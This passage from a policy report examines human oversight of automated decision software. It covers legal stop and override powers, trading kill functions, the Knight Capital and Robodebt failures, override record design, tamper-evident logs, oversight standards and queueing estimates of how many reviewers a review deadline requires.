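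Some products will reach the market without these controls even after the rules apply in December 2027. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, the exemption for existing systems covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. A city buying software in 2028 should therefore ask for a stop function in the contract, because an older design may not have to comply until August 2030.

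### Protecting the person who intervenes

Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, requires delivery and ride-hailing platforms to give their oversight staff the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A manager can't lawfully punish a reviewer for reopening too many couriers' accounts, but he might give another reason for dismissing her. Records showing that her overrides were well founded would help her prove that they were the real reason.

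The directive treats stopping the software differently, because that choice belongs to the platform and the individual reviewer has no right to make it. If oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", changing the software or discontinuing its use. Platforms must evaluate their systems with workers' representatives at least every two years, but the duty to act also applies when ordinary oversight uncovers a problem between evaluations.

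The EDPS checklist for EU institutions recommends a formal mechanism for "stop-the-line" authority, which would let operators pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risking reprisals. The phrase comes from car factories such as Toyota's, where assembly workers could stop production when they saw a defect. The checklist also calls for a documented way to settle disagreements, including those between a person and a system that reports high confidence in its output.

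One mistaken reviewer could then hold up thousands of decisions. The city could limit the damage by letting any reviewer pause automatic suspensions for two working days, and letting the risk officer end the pause earlier with written reasons. A mistaken pause would mean paying some people for two extra days, and the city can usually recover that money. Without this power, a reviewer who correctly spots a problem has to find a manager while the software continues to stop people's rent payments.

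### Discontinuing AI in US federal agencies

Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that doesn't follow its minimum practices. These include testing, impact assessments, staff training and, where appropriate, timely human review. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following them. An agency whose reviews are very late may therefore have to stop using the software, even if it works well. None of the other laws on decisions about people connects a late review to a shutdown in this way.

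The agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision. The agency must report a waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, publish a summary with its justification, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. An official who wants to keep non-compliant software running therefore has to justify it in writing. This is a better arrangement than the AI Act's, which doesn't cover restarting a stopped system.

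The memorandum also requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable" and consistent with the agency's existing practices. A fail-safe may work without a person, as in the memorandum's example of an AI safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for human approval if it is to prevent harm. An agency could therefore have a good fail-safe without giving its reviewers any stop powers.

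### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Stock market regulators have developed stop powers much further, because faulty trading software can ruin a firm within an hour. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets they use. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, behind each order. This lets them cancel only the orders of a faulty algorithm.

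The regulation covers most of what the laws on benefits, jobs and platform work leave open:

- Firms need a policy for using the kill function and a plan for the orders and positions that remain.
- They must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must test their arrangements every year.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the software must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
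- The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time. The risk staff can't report to the trader.
- Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.

In companion rules for trading venues, the European Union explains the five seconds as the longest time that still counts as nearly instantaneous. Under the regulation's first chapter, *General Organisational Requirements*, compliance staff must always be able to contact whoever can use the kill function, or have direct access to it themselves. Firms must also test whether the right people can reach each other outside trading hours.

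The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, adopted in November 2010, puts more weight on blocking bad orders before they reach the market. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply, and so is answerable for them before anything goes wrong.

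### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lacked such controls when its order system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders. On the eighth, the new orders activated a disused program that no longer counted how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million.

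Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the disused program, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Senior staff saw the account growing, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop the orders. One trading group elsewhere in the firm already had software that shut down certain strategies when they passed their limits.

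The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it malfunctioned or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Its engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too. Stopping all orders would not have required knowing the cause. If the losses had built up evenly, they would have come to about $10 million a minute, and a stop after five minutes would have limited them to around $51 million.

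Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, as NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records. Its trading loss was much larger and gave every other broker a strong reason to install a working kill function. The city in the benefits example has no such reason, because when its software wrongly suspends payments, the city saves money until somebody notices, and the claimants bear the loss. A law therefore has to give the city a reason to install one.

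Faults in benefits software are also harder to detect. Knight's screen showed a position growing far too fast, whereas a wrongful suspension looks like a justified one. The city can still copy the idea of an automatic limit. If the software normally suspends 100 payments a day, it could stop at 150 until a named official has checked a sample and turned it back on. The double-counted wages might add only 20 suspensions a day, too few to reach the limit, so the city should also count overrides by reason.

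### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years, although people inside and outside the government had pointed out its flaw. From 2015, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she had correctly reported no income while out of work, the calculation could show that she owed money. She then had to prove that she didn't, often with payslips several years old.

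The agency sent about 20,000 letters a year about such discrepancies before it automated the process, and about 20,000 a week afterwards. A preset limit on volume would have stopped the software almost immediately, but officials who wanted the increase would presumably have raised the limit.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the agency, told its leaders that the scheme was producing false debts, but she had no power to stop it. From March 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal. It accepted the rulings for the people in those cases but kept using averaging on everyone else.

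Officials stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two years and eight months after the first of Carney's rulings and about eight weeks after the Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful. By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

Carney's rulings were legally reasoned, binding overrides, but they protected only the people who had appealed. Front-line staff like Taylor lacked the stop power they needed. Senior officials had that power but didn't use it, so they needed a rule that required them to act. For example, when a tribunal finds a method unlawful, the law could give the agency 28 days either to appeal or to pause the method for everyone.

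### What system logs leave out

Taylor's warning also shows why an organisation should record requests to stop a system, including those it refuses. Refused requests don't appear in ordinary software logs because they change nothing in the software.

The AI Act relies heavily on such logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system is working. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the act doesn't specify which data to record. For remote biometric identification, however, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Even then, Article 12 doesn't require a record of why they accepted the match. Draft technical standards on logging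 may eventually fill in some of the detail.

Article 19, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

| Source | Who keeps the record | Must it include a person's reasons? | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | No | Six months |
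| Colorado's act | Deployer | Not expressly | Three years after the decision |
| ICO toolkit (guidance) | The organisation using the system | Yes, for overrides | None given |
| EDPS checklist (guidance) | The EU institution | Decisions must be traceable to their grounds | None given |

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. If the software suspends a benefit on 1 March and the recipient files a complaint on 20 August, the city may delete the log 12 days later, before anybody has looked at it. The AI Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a regulator could argue that a benefits office must keep logs at least as long as people can challenge its decisions. A simple rule would be to keep every log connected to a complaint until the case is over.

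The Colorado General Assembly chose a longer period, three years from the date of a consequential decision about a person. This suits overrides better than shutdowns. Pausing a system isn't such a decision, so it is unclear when the period for keeping a record of the pause would begin. A company could sensibly keep that record for three years after the last decision the pause affected. The act's examples of records include documentation of "material mitigation changes", which could cover a pause made to limit harm.

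A system log may contain little information about a review, even if it is kept for a long time. It might show that user 14 changed a case from "suspended" to "active" at 10:42. The entry would be the same whether the reviewer found the double-counted wage, followed a manager's order or clicked on the wrong line. If the reviewer left the suspension in place, there might be no entry at all. The ICO expects a record of what reviewers considered, which would distinguish these cases. Its toolkit also recommends a process for re-reviewing decisions in case a reviewer proves unreliable, which is much easier when the records identify who made each decision.

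*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against relying on an organisational chart to prove oversight. It says they need a named reviewer with the authority to make decisions, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

### A sample override record

The table shows two entries the city might make after its faulty update. In the first, a reviewer corrects one case. In the second, she asks for a pause and a manager refuses.

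| Field | Override | Refused request to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 4117, Tuesday 22 February 2028, 10:42 | 4163, Thursday 24 February 2028, 15:05 |
| Person and authority | Reviewer R-14, may override single cases | Reviewer R-14, may request a pause |
| System version | 6.2, installed 7 February | 6.2, installed 7 February |
| Scope | One claimant | All suspensions where the employer's name has changed, 310 so far |
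| Software's result | Suspend for undeclared income of €640 a month | Suspend |
| Evidence | Two payslips and the employer's letter, opened at 10:21 | 24 overrides since Monday for the same reason |
| Reviewer's reason | The software counted one wage twice | The fault probably affects most of these cases |
| Decision | R-14 restores the payment | Manager M-3 refuses at 16:30 |
| Reason for refusal | Not applicable | Too few staff to decide the cases by hand |
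| Interim measure | None | Staff check 50 of the 310 cases |
| Next check | After the software's next run | Monday 28 February, by the risk officer |
| Effect | €310 in missed benefit paid on 23 February | Recorded on 28 February in entry 4190 |

The next check in the first column guards against a common fault. If the software runs again overnight with the same bad data, it may suspend the claimant a second time, and she would have to ask for another review.

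Suppose entry 4190 records that 44 of the 50 suspensions were wrong and that the manager has now paused the whole class. The software had been making about 22 such suspensions each working day, so by waiting two more working days the city suspended about 44 more payments, probably about 39 of them by mistake. The manager's reason may have been honest, but the record shows that a staff shortage prolonged the harm, and the city's leaders can no longer claim they were not told.

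Managers may try to keep such entries out of the record by asking staff to raise problems by phone. Reviewers should therefore be able to file a request directly, and the system should give them a dated receipt. If a manager doesn't respond by the end of the next working day, the request could go automatically to the risk officer.

Managers who know their refusals are recorded may agree to every pause to protect themselves, so the record should also include the reasons for pauses and their consequences, including any payments the city couldn't recover. A manager who refuses a weak request after checking a good sample of cases has little reason to worry about the recorded refusal.

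The form also takes time. At three minutes an entry, a reviewer who handles 12 cases a day would spend 36 minutes on records. The software can fill in the time, version, scope and list of opened documents, so she only has to write the reason. She should write it in her own words, because a menu of standard reasons would have no option for a fault that nobody has seen before. Adding a short code to each written reason would still let the risk officer count similar cases.

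### Making changes to the record detectable

An official embarrassed by entry 4163 might want to change it. Tamper-evident logging doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people discover the change. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one.

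1. The system calculates a fingerprint for the first entry.
2. It adds that fingerprint to the second entry and calculates a new fingerprint from the two together.
3. It repeats this for each new entry, so that every fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries.
4. Once a day, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the city's control, such as a regulator.

In symbols, with H as the hash function:

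fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1).

If the official changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 4163, that entry no longer produces the fingerprint stored with it. He could recalculate the fingerprint, but then entry 4164 and all later entries wouldn't match. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, but the final fingerprint would then differ from the one the regulator already held, which is why the fourth step matters. To correct an honest mistake, staff add a new entry that refers to the old one.

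The method can't reveal that a reviewer wrote a false reason, or that a manager persuaded her not to file a request. The official could also alter an entry on the day it was made, before the city sent out that day's fingerprint. The city can shorten this period by sending a fingerprint every hour, which takes very little data because each one is only a few dozen characters long.

Permanent records can also conflict with the duty to delete personal data that an organisation no longer needs. The city can store names and case details in a separate file and put only a fingerprint of that file in the chain. It should add a long random number to the details before calculating the fingerprint, or someone could guess a claimant's name and test whether it matched. The city can later delete the details and the random number without breaking the chain.

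### The privacy of reviewers

Override records show when each reviewer worked, how long she kept a document open, and how often she disagreed with the software or her colleagues. The GDPR protects this information about reviewers just as it protects the claimants' data, so the city needs a lawful reason to collect it and can't use it freely for other purposes.

A manager who ranks reviewers by their overrides will discourage them from overriding. If the usual rate is 8% and one reviewer reaches 20%, he may conclude that she is careless, when she may equally have received most of the cases involving a change of employer. Under the Platform Work Directive, punishing her for using her authority would be unlawful, but reviewers in other fields often lack this protection. Even with it, she would find it hard to challenge a manager who quietly gave her less interesting work.

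The EDPS recommends measuring how often operators override the system and how often they agree with each other. Both figures can help an institution improve its oversight if it examines them by system and type of case. Using them as targets for individual operators would be a mistake, since an operator can reach a target by changing a few doubtful decisions.

Codes such as R-14 give reviewers some privacy. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command, perhaps the data protection officer, could keep the list that links codes to names. The risk officer could then see all the entries for R-14 and confirm that the reviewer had the right training without learning her name. The city would allow access to the name only for specified purposes, such as investigating suspected bribery, and would log every lookup.

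The claimant usually needs to know that her reviewer was qualified and hadn't made the original decision. The city can tell her this without naming the reviewer. Withholding names matters most where reviewers might face threats, such as when they ban people from an online platform. If a claimant alleges that the reviewer is her former husband, someone independent can check the list of reviewers.

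Replacing reviewers' names with codes doesn't help much in an office with three reviewers, where colleagues can work out who made an entry from its date. The main protection there has to be a rule on how managers may use the records. For instance, managers could use a reviewer's entries to correct mistakes and arrange training, but not to discipline her for disagreeing with the software unless an independent check found that she had ignored the evidence. The same rule should apply to reviewers who almost never override the software.

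## Technical standards for human oversight

The sample override record for the housing benefit city has 12 fields, and the AI Act prescribes almost none of them. Legislators usually leave such details to technical standards, which expert committees write through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards are voluntary, but they can acquire legal force.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

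CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, explains that the AI Act regulates AI through the EU's product safety system. Under that system, the law sets broad requirements and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. The Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) covered record keeping and human oversight 18 months before the act became law.

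Once the bodies have published a standard, the Commission can cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. If a provider follows the cited standard, authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity.

If a regulator doubts that anyone could stop the city's benefits software safely, the provider must show that its stop function satisfies Article 14, unless it followed a harmonised standard. In that case, the regulator must show that the system violates the act despite following the standard, or challenge the standard itself.

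The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14's controls, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The city, as deployer, decides how many reviewers to hire and how quickly they answer. Even a harmonised standard with a review deadline would therefore not create a presumption that the city had enough staff.

Elsewhere, standards become binding mainly through contracts. The city could require in its tender that the software's logs meet a named standard, and a supplier whose logs fell short would be in breach of contract even if no law required such logs. Public bodies buy a lot of software, so a clause that many of them copied could change what suppliers offer all their customers.

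A court can also treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the state replaced in 2026, offered a defence to companies that corrected their own violations and followed a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001. But a court can find that common practice falls short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most of the industry didn't supply them. A company that followed a weak oversight standard could be held liable for the same reason.

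### The state of the drafts in December 2026

The Commission can't yet cite a European standard on logging or human oversight because the standards on both are still drafts. In February, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE, described a single planned standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 has since split it into three parts, numbered prEN 18229-1 to 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

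The logging part went out for comment on 28 May, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as its planned publication date. Consultation ran until 20 August, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The human oversight part followed on 7 August, and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives 7 October as the end of the comment period. If that part also takes a year from consultation to publication, it will appear in August 2027, less than four months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, and the Commission would still have to cite it.

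Other drafts could delay the logging standard. It relies on separate texts on quality management, risk management and AI system logging, none of which had been published as of May. CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU*, a guide for a related group of standards, requires referenced texts to be published already. If Joint Technical Committee 21 has to follow the same rule, a delay to the risk management text will also delay the logging standard.

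Until the harmonised standards arrive, providers have interim guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Following it creates no presumption of conformity. If the standards come too late, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which do create that presumption.

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so the standards' numbers begin with "ISO/IEC". A 1991 agreement lets ISO and CEN avoid writing the same text twice. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis for logging, and that the European text connects it to the AI Act.

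The table shows how far each text provides for the three duties.

| Standard | Stage | Review deadline | Override record | Capacity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft, consultation closed in August 2026 | No | Partly, for biometric identification | No |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Draft | Not in its stated scope | Not in its stated scope | Not in its stated scope |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft, consultation closed in October 2026 | A clause on "reaction timeframe" | Documentation of reviews, for biometric identification | A clause on overload, but no public report |
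| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Published in 2023 | No | Event logs, with details left to the organisation | No |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | Draft, ballot closed in February 2026 | Could only recommend one | Could only recommend one | Could only recommend one |
| ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging | Final draft since June 2026 | No | Partly, with an override as one type of event | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Published in April 2024 | No | No | No |

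According to its scope, ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is a guidance document, so it can contain only recommendations.

### Reaction times and stop functions

The "reaction timeframe" in the human oversight draft most likely means the time in which someone must intervene to prevent harm, rather than a deadline for answering a claimant, because the contents list that DIN published places it between identifying risk scenarios and choosing oversight measures. This time might be a second for an industrial robot, or three days for the city if that is how long a claimant has between a suspension and the next rent payment. Requiring a provider to state this period would help the city by telling it how quickly its staff must notice a fault, but a claimant who asks for a review still wouldn't know when to expect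 an answer.

The next clauses deal with cases where nobody could intervene in real time, and with "overload and conflict". The clause on overload and conflict comes closer to addressing reviewer capacity than anything else in these texts. A strict version would require the provider to state how many alerts one overseer can handle in an hour, and a loose one would only require the provider to consider the problem. The draft also has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state.

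ISO defines a "safe state", a term the AI Act leaves undefined. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) describes it as a state that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". A halt that also stopped people's rent money would not meet that definition.

TS 8200 treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. To be controllable, a system must be able to show its state to a controller and must carry out the controller's instructions. The city's software would fail the first requirement if its screen showed the day's total suspensions but not the reasons for them, because a manager couldn't then see that one class had gone wrong. It would fail the second if suspensions already in the queue went through after someone pressed "pause".

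A system can meet both conditions without giving any person stop power, because the controller may be another piece of software. TS 8200 also sets no time limit for handing over control. It says the transfer ideally happens within "reasonable" limits.

### What the logging drafts would record

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, lists a "user override event" as an example of an event in a log. A log entry can contain a timestamp, source, event type, severity level and the data involved. The draft allows people to write entries by hand, so a reviewer could record her reason for an override, but the example does not require her to. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the same draft, lists human interventions among the triggers for logging and includes user IDs in the logged data where privacy permits.

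The European draft has a narrower purpose. It explains traceability under the AI Act as the ability to tell from the logs whether a system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A regulator can check that without knowing why a reviewer disagreed with the software. The draft's clause on the people involved in a review applies only to remote biometric identification.

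Another provision in CEN-CENELEC's logging draft could help claimants more. It defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen. A provider could therefore have the software record every review still open when its deadline passed, which would give the city a dated list of the deadlines it had missed.

The second provision requires logs to last long enough for someone to identify any foreseeable irreversible harm and trace its cause. That could be much longer than the act's six-month minimum. However, the provider assesses whether a harm is reversible. It might class a missed benefit payment as reversible because the city can pay the money later, although the claimant may have lost her flat by then.

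### Why management standards leave out the numbers

Product standards set many numerical limits. Under Europe's toy safety standard, for example, a toy for children under three fails the choking test if any part fits inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. The same cylinder works for every toy because its size is based on young children's throats.

A management standard describes how an organisation should run itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published as *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. No single review deadline or number of reviewers would suit a hospital, a bank and a firm with four employees, so the standard requires each organisation to determine and provide the resources it needs and to check whether its arrangements work. An auditor mostly checks that the organisation has taken these steps.

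As a result, an organisation can obtain a certificate for a process that serves people badly. The city could give itself 90 days to review a suspended benefit, write that deadline into its procedures and meet it every time. An auditor might find nothing wrong, even though most claimants would miss three rent payments while they waited.

The ISO/IEC 24970 draft points out that developers can't fully know what is worth recording until a system is running. Nobody designing the city's software would have thought to log changes in employers' names, so a duty to keep reconsidering which events to log is better than a fixed list. This argument doesn't apply to review deadlines, because the city knows before it installs the software that rent is due every month.

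### A clause that an auditor could test

"The organisation shall provide sufficient resources for timely review" is hard to fail. A testable clause has to say what to measure, when the measurement starts and stops, and what result counts as a failure. For the city, it might read:

- The deployer publishes a review deadline in days for each type of decision, no longer than the law allows.
- The period starts when the deployer receives a request and ends when it sends a reasoned answer.
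- Every late answer is a failure, and the deployer records its cause.
- A person on duty can halt new suspensions within ten minutes. The deployer tests this twice a year, once outside office hours.
- The deployer publishes the number of requests, late answers and reviewer hours every quarter.

An auditor could test the first three points with a spreadsheet of dates and the fourth with a stopwatch. Checking whether override records contain specific reasons takes longer, because somebody has to read them, but a sample is enough. If more than 5% of the records had no specific reason, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them over 95% of the time:

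1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.

Different sectors could use the same clause with different numbers. A ten-minute limit would be far too long for a trading firm and needlessly strict for software that ranks grant applications once a year. A standard could put these figures in an annex for each sector, or leave a blank that the deployer must fill in and publish. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, and their hospital example includes the time allocated to reviewing the software's output. If a clause required deployers to state that time in minutes, auditors could compare it with the logs.

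### Who writes the standards and who can read them

Critics object that the companies a standard will bind write much of it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members it had identified on Joint Technical Committee 21 worked for companies or consultancies. Employers can pay staff to attend years of meetings, while a tenants' association can rarely spare anyone. Trade unions follow the work, and ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is an attempt to involve more groups, but national standards bodies cast the votes. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the page where the British standards body invites comments on the human oversight draft, shows four comments.

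The standards bodies also sell their texts. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft and at least €74.40 for the draft of ISO/IEC 42105. Someone whose benefit has stopped would have to spend about €180 on the two drafts to find out what her reviewer should do. In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), a case about toy safety standards, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them overrode the Commission's reasons for refusing access. The judgment should help people get access to an oversight standard once the Commission has cited it, but it does not make drafts or ordinary ISO standards free.

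Defenders of standards bodies reply that these bodies supply detail that legislators cannot. A parliament is badly placed to choose a timestamp format or decide what happens when a log's memory is full, and it can't amend a statute whenever the technology changes. People who build these systems know which requirements are feasible, and excluding them would produce worse standards. Income from selling the standards helps pay for developing them.

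That reply is convincing about the format of an override record but much weaker about how long a person should go without income while waiting for a review, because engineers have no special knowledge of what delay is fair. Legislators have already set deadlines of two weeks for couriers and 72 hours for urgent medical treatment. A standards committee could add to those laws by specifying which logged event starts the period and what a reply must contain before the software may mark a review as finished.

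## How many reviewers a deadline requires

A two-week deadline commits an organisation to having enough reviewers, even if the law never mentions staff. Rearranging the earlier formula for the longest sustainable review time gives the number:

reviewers needed = requests per day × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day.

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 200,000 decisions a month. It refuses or cuts a benefit in 15% of them, and people contest 8% of those 30,000 adverse decisions. The agency then receives 2,400 requests for review a month, or 120 on each of 20 working days. If a proper review takes 45 minutes and each reviewer has six productive hours a day, it needs

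120 × 45 ÷ 360 = 15 reviewers.

Reviewers have fewer productive hours than paid hours, and productive hours are harder to measure. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook could estimate them for its content moderators by subtracting periods without mouse or keyboard activity. If the agency's reviewers had five productive hours a day instead of six, it would need 18 reviewers instead of 15. Absences also increase the number needed. With six productive hours a day, but each reviewer away on 15% of working days, the agency must employ about 18 people to have 15 at work.

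Under Little's law, the long-run average number of open cases equals the average number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days a case stays open. John Little published a proof in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) reviews its uses since. An agency that averages 1,200 open requests and 120 new ones per working day takes an average of ten working days to answer. If it reports an average of four days, at least one of its figures is wrong.

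The law applies to a queue that is roughly stable over time. When a queue is growing, dividing the backlog by the number of cases finished per day still gives a rough estimate of how many days a new request will wait.

### One reviewer short

With 14 reviewers, the agency finishes 112 cases a day, and the backlog grows by eight cases a day. After 70 working days the backlog is 560 cases, and a new request waits five working days. After about 140 working days, or seven months, the backlog reaches 1,120 cases, which take ten working days to clear, and new requests start to miss the two-week deadline. A regulator who checked the agency's punctuality after six months would have found no missed deadlines.

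The agency can avoid the breach by hiring one more reviewer or by cutting the average review from 45 minutes to 42. At 42 minutes, 14 reviewers can finish 120 cases a day. If requests then double, the same 14 can keep up by spending 21 minutes on each case.

| Requests per day | Reviewers | Minutes per review | Cases finished per day | Effect on a two-week deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15 | 45 | 120 | Met, with nothing to spare |
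| 120 | 14 | 45 | 112 | Missed for requests made after about 140 working days |
| 120 | 14 | 42 | 120 | Met |
| 240 | 14 | 45 | 112 | Missed for requests made after about nine working days |
| 240 | 14 | 21 | 240 | Met |

Reviews look equally punctual in the first and last rows, but reviewers in the last row spend less than half as long on each case. Delay, review time and volume therefore have to be read together.

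Shortening reviews may save less time than it seems to. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team that checks AI output and later has to repair the errors it missed. They count the time for each case as the checking time plus the expected repair time. By the same reasoning, if saving three minutes per review causes an extra 5% of the benefits agency's cases to come back, and each of those takes another 90 minutes, the average case takes 42 + 0.05 × 90 = 46.5 minutes, which is 1.5 minutes more than with the 45-minute review.

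Their model also gives a reason for careful people to check less when they are busy. A reviewer examines an output only if

probability of error > cost of a minute's delay to the queue ÷ (effectiveness of a minute's checking × cost of a missed error).

Delay matters more when the queue is longer, so reviewers let more outputs through unexamined. In one of the paper's numerical examples, risky outputs become more common, the team gets busier, and the threshold for examining an output rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. These figures are calculated for rational reviewers, not observed in real ones. Someone with a legal duty to review every request can't skip any, but can still spend less time on each.

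According to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), patent examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion, and they then search less, grant more patents, and grant weaker ones. Less searching favours patent applicants, because an examiner usually needs to find an earlier invention to justify a refusal, but a benefits reviewer who searches less is more likely to leave the software's refusal in place.

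### Random variation and short deadlines

Fifteen reviewers can only just keep up with the average number of requests, and requests don't arrive at an even rate. If 100 people ask on Monday and 140 on Tuesday, the reviewers have idle time on Monday that they can't save for Tuesday. Green explains in *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, a guide to staffing hospitals, that capacity must therefore exceed average demand. In her example, an emergency room receives ten patients an hour and each doctor treats two an hour, so it needs at least six doctors, not five. By the same rule, the agency needs at least 16 reviewers.

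The effect is easiest to see with a single reviewer. If requests arrive independently and review times vary widely, a standard result is

average time to completion = average review time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy).

When a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a case takes five times as long as the review itself, including the wait. If a review takes 45 minutes, that is under four hours. When she is busy 95% of the time, a case takes 20 times as long as the review, or two and a half working days. Increasing her workload by less than a fifth makes the delay four times as long.

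Uneven review times make this worse. Bartolucci and Vivo give the general formula for the wait before a review begins:

average wait = [*u* ÷ (1 − *u*)] × [(1 + *c*²) ÷ 2] × average review time,

where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If every review took exactly 45 minutes, *c* would be 0 and the wait would be half as long as in the single-reviewer example, where *c* is 1. If a few enormous files pushed *c* up to 2, it would be two and a half times as long.

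Long cases cause much less delay when a larger team shares one queue, because each occupies only one reviewer. With 16 reviewers, the agency's average wait before a review begins would be about 33 minutes, even though the reviewers are busy 94% of the time. That wait hardly matters against a two-week deadline, but the agency has to watch whether the backlog is growing from month to month.

When a deadline is measured in minutes, random variation can decide whether the organisation meets it. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving an additional queue of Facebook posts to a review team in Texas. In the simulation, the share of time the reviewers were busy rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds, or about 22 minutes. That delay makes little difference to a two-week deadline, but it matters to a shopper waiting at the till because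 software has blocked their card payment.

Predictable peaks also matter when deadlines are short. US health insurers have 72 hours to answer urgent requests, and weekends count. If an insurer's clinicians work only on weekdays, they must answer requests from Friday evening and early Saturday on Monday, because these fall due before staff arrive on Tuesday. The insurer could have enough reviewers for its average weekly workload but too few on Mondays.

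### Surges after a faulty update

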